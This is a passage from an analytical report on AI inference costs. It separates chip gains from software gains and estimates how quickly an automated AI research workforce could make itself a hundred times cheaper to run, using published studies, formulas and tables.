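For each unit of 8-bit arithmetic, then, the world's chips became 1.77 times as good at running agents in a year. If chips were improving at the same rate when Gundlach and colleagues collected their prices, the open-model declines should be divided by 1.77 as well as 1.43. That would leave algorithmic progress of 1.8 times a year on GPQA Diamond and 1.9 on AIME, instead of 3.2 and 3.3, and the 90 percent intervals would include the possibility of no algorithmic progress.

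This correction is probably too large. Science and mathematics questions have short prompts, so they benefit less from extra memory than agents with long contexts do. Providers also had fewer of the new chips in 2024 and 2025. Blackwell's share of spending in Epoch AI's sales data rose from almost zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 79 percent at the end of 2025, and newly sold chips take time to install. The true rate for that period is more likely between the corrected and uncorrected figures, a factor of roughly two to three a year.

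How much better one chip is than another depends on how the operator uses them, so no single number can describe the difference. Nexithon Technologies reports a test in which a rack of Rubin chips produced 48,929 tokens a second while serving 1,536 requests at once, or 32 per user. With five requests, the same type of system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 per user. Total output was 61 times as high with 1,536 requests as with five.

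### Gains that need new chips and new software together

Some of the largest recent savings came from software that works well only on new hardware. For example, quantizing to 4 bits saves memory on both an H100 and a Blackwell chip, but only the Blackwell chip can also do the arithmetic faster. The faster arithmetic matters most with large batches and compressed caches, where arithmetic is the bottleneck.

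Linked racks have an even larger effect, because they let wide expert parallelism spread a mixture-of-experts model over 72 chips instead of the eight in a single server. If DeepSeek-R1 is stored at one byte per weight, each Blackwell chip takes 10.5 milliseconds to read its share of the weights when the model is split across eight chips, and 1.2 milliseconds when it is split across 72.

An operator could also spread the model over 72 H100s in nine servers, but by Erdil's figures the links between servers are a ninth as fast as those within a server. Each chip would spend less time reading, but much of the time saved would go to waiting for data from the other chips.

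Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an article from an investment firm, cites a SemiAnalysis test of a B200 chip running DeepSeek-R1. The chip produced 941 tokens a second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack, a 4.4-fold gain with no change to the chip.

SemiAnalysis' costs for GLM 5, an open model with 744 billion weights, show a similar gap. The test used 4-bit numbers, 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. The B300 and GB300 are both Blackwell Ultra chips and cost almost the same to own, at $2.26 and $2.31 an hour. The prices below are per million tokens, counting both input and output.

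| Output speed for each user | B300 in an eight-chip server | GB300 in a 72-chip rack | Rack advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest of three | $0.242 | $0.061 | 4.0 times |
| Middle | $0.358 | $0.086 | 4.2 times |
| Fastest | $0.491 | $0.364 | 1.3 times |

At the slowest speed, the rack setup handled about 1,010 requests at once and the server about 20. At the fastest speed, the rack setup handled about 81. According to SemiWiki, batches become so small at very high speeds that the work stays within a group of eight chips, so the extra links no longer help.

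Larger models benefit more from the rack. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 rack produced up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as an eight-chip H200 server on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but up to 80 times as much on Kimi K3. One likely reason is that K3 does not fit in the server. Its 2.8 trillion weights fill about 1,400 GB even at 4 bits each, and eight H200s have only 1,128 GB of memory. A provider with H200s would have to split the model across servers and use the slower links between them.

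New hardware can also run well below its potential for months. AMD's MI355X produced 192 tokens a second with the Qwen3.5 model in February 2026 and 3,660 in May, after developers made three changes to an open-source serving program, according to Wing. Software alone raised the chip's output 19-fold, but the chip had been capable of the higher speed from the start.

Comparing two chips therefore also means comparing the software available for each. With doubleAI's tuned program, B200s ran faster than every comparable published GB300 setup, although the GB300 is the better chip.

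### Why the order of counting matters

When the gains from chips and software depend on each other, we cannot tell from the data how much of a saving belongs to each. Suppose a provider replaces old eight-chip servers with new racks and also adopts software that spreads a model's experts across many chips and uses 4-bit arithmetic. The table gives invented figures for tokens per dollar, with the starting point set to 1.

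| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old chips | 1 | 1.5 |
| New chips | 2 | 12 |

The provider ends up with 12 times as many tokens per dollar. Counting the software first credits it with a 1.5-fold gain and the chips with the remaining eightfold gain. Counting the chips first credits them with a twofold gain and the software with the remaining sixfold gain. In logarithms, software's share of the total gain is 16 percent if it is counted first and 72 percent if it is counted second.

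The difference comes from the part of the gain that needs both:

joint gain = total gain ÷ (software gain on old chips × chip gain with old software)

In this example, the joint gain is 12 ÷ (1.5 × 2), or fourfold. Splitting it equally between chips and software would put software's share of the total gain at 44 percent, but the equal split is only a convention, because neither change would have produced the joint gain without the other.

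Gundlach and colleagues in effect count the chips first, removing the gain implied by arithmetic per dollar and assigning the rest, including joint gains, to algorithms. Li's index is closer to counting the software first, because it treats better memory and links as hardware progress even when only newer software can make full use of them. This explains part of the difference between the estimates of 3.2 and 1.8 times a year.

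New racks often arrive before anyone has written good software for them, so much of the decline in market prices tends to come later, when the software improves. Someone looking only at when prices fell could conclude that the hardware contributed little.

Changes in chip rental prices can also distort the split. Gundlach and colleagues adjust for a steady improvement in what a dollar of chips can do, but many hosts rent their chips, and rents can rise. A similar study of 2026, when rents rose, would show slower algorithmic progress even if software improved as quickly as before.

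### What past rates imply for installed chips

A developer with a fixed stock of chips can get only the software gains those chips allow, which in the invented example are 1.5-fold on the old chips and sixfold on the new ones. An AI research workforce that started on recently installed racks with immature software could therefore cut costs quickly at first. But the largest AI companies already spread a model's experts across many chips, so they have probably made much of that saving.

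Small differences in the yearly rate become important for large cuts. If the first human-level AI researcher needed a hundredfold reduction in cost before its developer could run it widely, the time required at each rate would be:

| Yearly decline | Basis | Time for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 13 times | Roodman's estimate, all causes | 1.8 years |
| 3.2 times | Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | 4 years |
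| 1.8 times | The same estimate with the correction from Li's index | 8 years |

These times assume that progress continues at its past pace. Human researchers set that pace, and a large AI workforce might move faster. But past progress also depended on a rapidly growing supply of computation. The computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Developers used some of it to train small models for longer and to build large teacher models for distillation. The resulting savings appear as algorithmic progress in a price regression, but a developer with a fixed stock of chips might not be able to repeat them as quickly.

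Gundlach and colleagues also found that a fixed budget can slow progress. On GPQA Diamond, frontier models improved at a rate that would raise a score from 50 to 79 percent in a year. With the cost of running the test held constant, the score would reach only 66 percent. The difference was much smaller in mathematics. These figures include the benefit of cheaper chips, and a developer that could not buy those chips would lose that benefit.

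Prices have fallen fastest for new capabilities, which is encouraging for the cost of running a newly built AI researcher. Even if chips improved 2.5-fold a year, as the correction from Li's index suggests, other causes would still account for a factor of 12 in the 31-fold decline at the highest GPQA Diamond scores. But the 31-fold figure includes closed models, so part of the decline comes from companies dropping the premium they charged at launch. A developer that runs its own model for research never pays that premium, so its costs would fall more slowly than the market price.

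## What a large automated research workforce could and could not speed up

An AI that can do research could cut inference costs faster than human researchers have, because a company could run thousands of copies at once. Those copies would still have to wait for training runs, experiments and factories, and they would use up the easiest improvements sooner.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In each loop, AI does work that makes AI better or more plentiful, and the additional AI can then do more of that work.

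| Loop | Work that AI would take over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | All research at companies that design chips, run chip factories or supply their machines | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% | 10⁶ times |
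| Chip production | All labor for building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10⁵ times |

The last column gives the possible growth in effective compute, which is the available computation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. The figure for chip production includes only energy captured on Earth.

The delays are the best-supported numbers in the table, because companies already train models and build factories.

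The estimated chances of acceleration are based on both data and judgment. For software, the data are past efficiency gains in several fields of AI. For chips, 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that from 1971 to 2011, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold and the computing power of a chip grew a million-fold, or 20 doublings of computing power for about four doublings of investment. Forethought expects a lower return in future because AI would at first add only research and not the equipment that past investment also paid for, but how much lower is a guess. The 80 percent chance for chip production rests mostly on the economic argument that twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, and no existing industry works that way.

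Estimates of how much room for improvement remains are mostly judgment. For software, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assume that the first human-level AI will take 10²⁹ operations to train, while a human brain learns with about 10²⁴. Closing that gap would give a factor of 10⁵. The other factor of 10⁷ is their very uncertain estimate of how far software could improve beyond the brain. For chips, they expect a factor of about 100 from current technology and the rest from approaching Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for ordinary computation.

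The software figure also covers only training efficiency. It does not show that a trained model could become a trillion times cheaper to run on an installed chip, which still has to read the model's weights through a memory connection with fixed bandwidth.

### Diminishing returns

Researchers can make each discovery only once. AI developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data, for example, and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of data. The next improvement usually takes more effort than the last.

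AI researchers have one advantage over human ones. When they halve the cost of running themselves, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Progress therefore speeds up only if the larger workforce more than makes up for the harder problems. Economists measure this with a ratio:

returns to efficiency research = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Suppose a company's chips run 1,000 AI researchers, who halve their own running cost in two months. The same chips can then run 2,000. If returns are 1, the next halving takes twice as much work, which the doubled workforce also finishes in two months. If returns are 0.7, the next halving takes 2.7 times as much work, so the doubled workforce needs 2.7 months, and each later halving takes about a third longer than the one before. If returns are above 1, each halving is quicker than the last.

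Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates the returns at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate is yearly growth in efficiency (0.92 in natural log units, or about 2.5-fold) divided by yearly growth in research staff (0.86, or about 2.4-fold). It is too close to the threshold of 1 to show whether cost cuts would speed up or slow down.

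The result depends heavily on which numbers go into the ratio. Half the weight in Tadepalli's efficiency figure comes from the 3.2-fold yearly decline in *The Price of Progress*. The rest comes from three studies of training efficiency, one of which implies almost no progress. Other reasonable choices give very different answers:

| Efficiency growth | Growth in research effort | Returns |
|---|---|---|
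| 3.2-fold a year, from prices alone | Staff at leading AI companies | 1.36 |
| 1.8-fold a year, the same figure with the correction from Li's index | Staff at leading AI companies | 0.68 |
| Tadepalli's combined figure | Staff and computation for experiments | 0.80 |
| Tadepalli's combined figure | Research and engineering staff across the whole sector | 4.4 |

The estimate in the last row is probably too high, because staff at the leading companies grew much faster than the sector and produced many of the improvements. Tadepalli lists other published estimates, ranging from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models.

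Cheaper AI is also not enough if humans still have to do part of the research, because that part slows the rest. Tadepalli therefore adds the condition that AI must learn new research tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli estimates these capability returns at 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22), based on the growing length of the tasks AI can complete, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck.

In simulations that varied all the inputs, both conditions held in 49 percent of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

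### Experiments also need chips

Tadepalli's calculation counts only the chips that run AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computation for experiments and for training as further possible bottlenecks. An AI researcher with an idea for a new attention design has to train models to test it, and those training runs compete for the same chips.

A simple formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), shows how much this could matter:

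software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computation^0.45

If a company increases its research labor fivefold and keeps the same chips for experiments, progress becomes 2.4 times as fast. To make progress five times as fast, it would need about 19 times as much labor. The exponents behind these figures are assumptions, and experiments could matter more or less than they imply.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labor can replace computation. They collected data on wages, staff numbers and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, so if companies can easily replace researchers with computation, they should have bought much more of it per employee.

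A company can make up for scarce computation with more labor if the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, but eventually cannot if it is below 1. The study's basic estimate was 2.58, which would mean that a large AI workforce could keep making progress on a fixed stock of chips.

They then considered that researchers may need to test ideas on models almost as large as the newest ones. As models grow, each test takes more computation:

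near-frontier experiments = x × research computation ÷ training computation

Here x is how many times more experiments a company can run by testing ideas on smaller models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. With this change, the elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

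Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points and no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, apart from x, so the data contain almost no information about what happens when that number changes. The assumption also conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent more computation on experiments in 2024 than on training its released models.

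### Improvements that work best at large scale

Past software progress may have depended on growing supplies of chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much training computation each one saved. Most saved less than half. Because the effects overlapped, the combined changes reduced computation 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

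Some improvements saved more computation in larger training runs. The most important was the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, the basis of current language models. In the experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of performance and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one.

The researchers extended these trends to training runs of the size common in 2023 and found a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM:

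352 (transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The first two factors grow with the size of the training run and account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. In a small run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only about 20-fold. A modern transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM can therefore appear to grow 63 percent a year just because developers train larger models.

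If future progress is similar, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would miss out on the gains that come from increasing scale. It would keep the gains it already has and could still invent designs that work well at its current scale. The study measured training, so it is only indirect evidence about the cost of running a model. Quantization and better scheduling, for instance, save chip time without a larger training run.

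The 352-fold figure also depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than DeepSeek's current models, so small errors in the measured trend would change the figure considerably.

### Getting more out of each experiment

A large AI workforce could respond to a shortage of experiments by testing more ideas on small models. The scale-dependence results suggest that this could overlook ideas that would save a lot in a large model but may look unremarkable in a small one. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage using only small models, by testing several sizes and following the trend. The AI workforce could do the same routinely and reserve large runs for the most promising ideas. It would still miss improvements that appear only above a certain model size.

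AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully. Suppose one idea in ten works when human researchers choose what to test. If AI researchers raised that to one in five, they would need half as many experiments for each success. Perfect choices would reduce the number of experiments by a factor of ten at most. Ideas also become harder to judge as researchers use up the obvious ones.

Cheaper inference would free chips for experiments as well. If a company uses half its chips to run AI researchers and half for experiments, halving the cost of inference lets it run the same researchers on a quarter of its chips. It can then run 1.5 times as many experiments. Even if inference became free, it could only double them:

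largest possible increase in experiments = total chips ÷ chips already used for experiments

The saving is larger when the experiments consist mostly of inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so cheaper inference makes each experiment cheaper.

How much experiments limit progress also depends on the kind of work. Tests of serving software need no training and little chip time, so a large AI workforce could try thousands of changes. Testing a new model design requires training runs at several sizes. Experiments therefore limit progress most on model redesign, where a company that already has good serving software also has the most left to gain.

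### How far hardware delays could shrink

AI could also shorten hardware delays, cutting the time from chip design to installation from about 20 months to seven in the most optimistic schedule described earlier. Forethought argues that the quickest improvements would come first, and that the resulting AI would then find ways to speed up the slower steps. For example, an existing factory can often start making a new chip design straight away, while a better lithography machine must first be built and installed.

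Companies would also have much more reason to spend money on speed. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human professional, earning $20 or even $200 an hour. Returns like that would let companies pay for factories in advance, build several at once and accept more waste. Industry can change quickly when the need is great enough, as when American car factories switched to making military planes in the Second World War. But those factories already had many of the workers and machines they needed, and very few factories could be converted to make leading-edge chips.

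Physical work would be harder for AI to speed up. Much chipmaking knowledge passes from experienced engineers to apprentices, so an AI would have little written material to learn it from. Testing a new manufacturing process requires real wafers, which spend weeks in the factory. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI heavily but that it helps them less with laboratory work. Robots could eventually do more of the physical work, though robotics has advanced more slowly than language models.

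Even if AI greatly sped up hardware production, new chips could arrive too late to affect inference costs in the first year. If AI halved the time needed to build a factory from three years to 18 months, the factory would then need several more months to produce finished chips.

### Whether AI is already speeding up research

The best evidence so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

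The estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have risen on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was.

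METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration in AI R&D at Anthropic. It is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

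Tadepalli argues that AI's share of the speed-up is below 50 percent. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computation for experiments, and that computation produces part of the speed-up. METR ruled out growth in training runs, which use chips for a different purpose than experiments do.

This disagreement matters a great deal for a company that cannot get more chips. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labor and research computation doubles the speed of progress, but doubling labor alone raises it by only 46 percent. If Anthropic's acceleration depended on having more chips for experiments, a company with a fixed number of chips would speed up less.

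AI has done less well at inventing new methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading AI agents to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The test was narrow because it covered only one technique, but together with Maxwell's success at tuning serving software, it suggests that AI in 2026 was better at optimizing a known system than at inventing a new one.

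None of these studies measured inference costs. A company can use faster research to build more capable models that cost just as much to run, as developers have mostly done so far.

### A hundredfold cost cut

Suppose again that an AI researcher has to become a hundred times cheaper. If costs fall by a constant factor each year, the time required is:

years = ln(100) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

If software alone keeps cutting inference costs at its past rate of about threefold a year, a 100-fold cut takes 4.2 years. If new chips cut costs by a further factor of 1.4 a year, it takes 3.2 years.

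If AI made software research five times as fast, costs would fall 243-fold (3⁵) in a year, and the hundredfold cut would take ten months. New chips would bring that forward by only about two weeks. 80,000 Hours cites a more cautious estimate by Davidson, in which AI most likely fits three years of progress into one. At that speed, the cut would take 17 months.

The ten-month figure assumes constant returns, meaning that the growing number of AI researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty of the work. For other values, the simplest model gives:

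years for an N-fold cut = (N^q − 1) ÷ (q × starting rate), with q = 1 ÷ returns − 1

The starting rate is 5 × ln(3), or about 5.5 a year. The formula assumes that AI does all the research, that the company uses every saving to run more AI researchers, and that those researchers never duplicate one another's work.

Better serving software can also raise a large AI company's output only so far, perhaps to 1.4 times its present level. Suppose serving software contributes a factor of 1.3 to the threefold yearly decline and better models contribute the other 2.3. This split is invented, since no study has measured it. At five times the normal speed and with constant returns, serving software would reach its limit after about three months, and any further decline would have to come from better models.

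| Returns to research | Software, no ceiling | With a ceiling on serving gains | With the ceiling and new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.52 (top of Tadepalli's interval) | 3 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli's estimate) | 9 months | 11 months | 10 months |
| 1 | 10 months | 12 months | 11 months |
| 0.7 | 2.6 years | 3.4 years | 2.3 years |
| 0.45 (bottom of the interval) | 41 years | 54 years | 5.4 years |

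The limit on savings from serving software adds a few weeks or months in most rows of the table, while the returns to research can change the total time from months to decades. New chips hardly matter when returns are high, because the company finishes before many arrive, but they become the main source of savings when returns are low.

The bottom row shows a longer time than the 4.2 years that human researchers would need at their past rate, because that rate depended on a research staff that more than doubled every year. With a fixed stock of chips, the AI workforce grows only as fast as the AI gets cheaper, and at returns of 0.45 that is too slow to keep up as the problems get harder. The row is also a pessimistic combination, since it starts from a threefold yearly decline, while the low end of Tadepalli's interval mostly reflects slower efficiency progress.

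A company would cut costs much more slowly if it sold the saved chip time to customers and kept the same number of AI researchers. With returns of 1, costs would fall 6.5-fold in the first year, but the full hundredfold cut would take 18 years. At the high chip rents of 2026, the company would give up a lot of revenue if it used all the saved chip time for research.

The table also leaves out the chips needed for experiments. If the AI workforce increases labor fivefold but the number of chips for testing ideas stays the same, Greenblatt's formula implies that research would go 2.4 times as fast, not five times. With constant returns and no ceiling, the cut would then take 21 months instead of ten.

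Training time limits the fastest cases as well. If each new model takes three months to train, a company can complete only three rounds in ten months, and each would have to cut costs 4.6-fold. By comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses about a third as many weights per output token as the larger V4-Pro. Three months is not a strict minimum, because smaller models take less time to train. Quantization and post-training changes could also cut costs between rounds.

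A smaller cost cut depends much less on these assumptions. If returns are constant, a tenfold cut takes five months. With returns of 0.7 and no ceiling, it takes about nine months, and the next tenfold cut takes nearly two more years. A developer whose AI researcher is ten times too expensive could therefore plausibly make it affordable within a year on its existing chips, even if research gets harder fairly quickly.
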